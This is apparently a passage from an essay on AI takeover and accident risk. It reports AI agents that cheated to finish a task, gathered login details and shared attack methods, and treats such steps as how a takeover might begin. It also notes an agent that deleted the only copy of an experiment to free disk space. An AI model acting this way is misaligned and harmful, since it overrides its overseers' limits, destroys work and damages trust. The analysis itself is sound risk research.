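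The incident is an imperfect test, because the agents were not trying to take power. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said the agent had cheated to do what it was asked and had not gone rogue. Nguyen and colleagues also reject the word "rogue". They blame failures of ordinary safeguards for which managers are responsible, and see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. An open attack on people would surely get a faster response. But a takeover would probably begin with steps like the ones these agents took, such as collecting login details and sharing methods of attack, and an AI might get many tries at those.

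An early failure may also stay private. Booth reports that California and New York require AI companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. The few-tries argument therefore applies best to the final, visible stage of a plan and only weakly to the preparations.

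### Disaster through error

The discussion so far has treated errors as obstacles to an intended catastrophe. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a post from January 2025, describes how incompetence alone could cause a disaster. An AI system that already controls something dangerous might cause one with a single bad action, without a long plan or any wish to do harm. In that case, the arithmetic about long chains of steps is irrelevant, and a higher error rate makes disaster more likely.

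The power-plant example from Hägele and colleagues is a disaster of this kind. A smaller one occurred when an agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free up disk space. Accidents are more limited than deliberate plans. A system that causes a reactor meltdown by mistake does not go on to attack the next reactor or hide what it has done, so rescuers can start work at once. It is also hard to see how an AI could take lasting control of people by accident, since holding on to power requires sustained effort. An accident could kill very many people only if somebody had connected the system to something capable of killing them.

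Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for accidents, because an AI that has accidents gets its power from people who decide to give it. They expect organizations to be slow to hand over dangerous tasks, and regulators to slow them further. But if their argument is right, people will also give AI systems more responsibility as the systems become more reliable, and the total number of accidents may still rise. If developers made disastrous errors ten times rarer per task, and customers responded by giving AI agents a hundred times as many tasks in which such an error is possible, disasters would become ten times as common.
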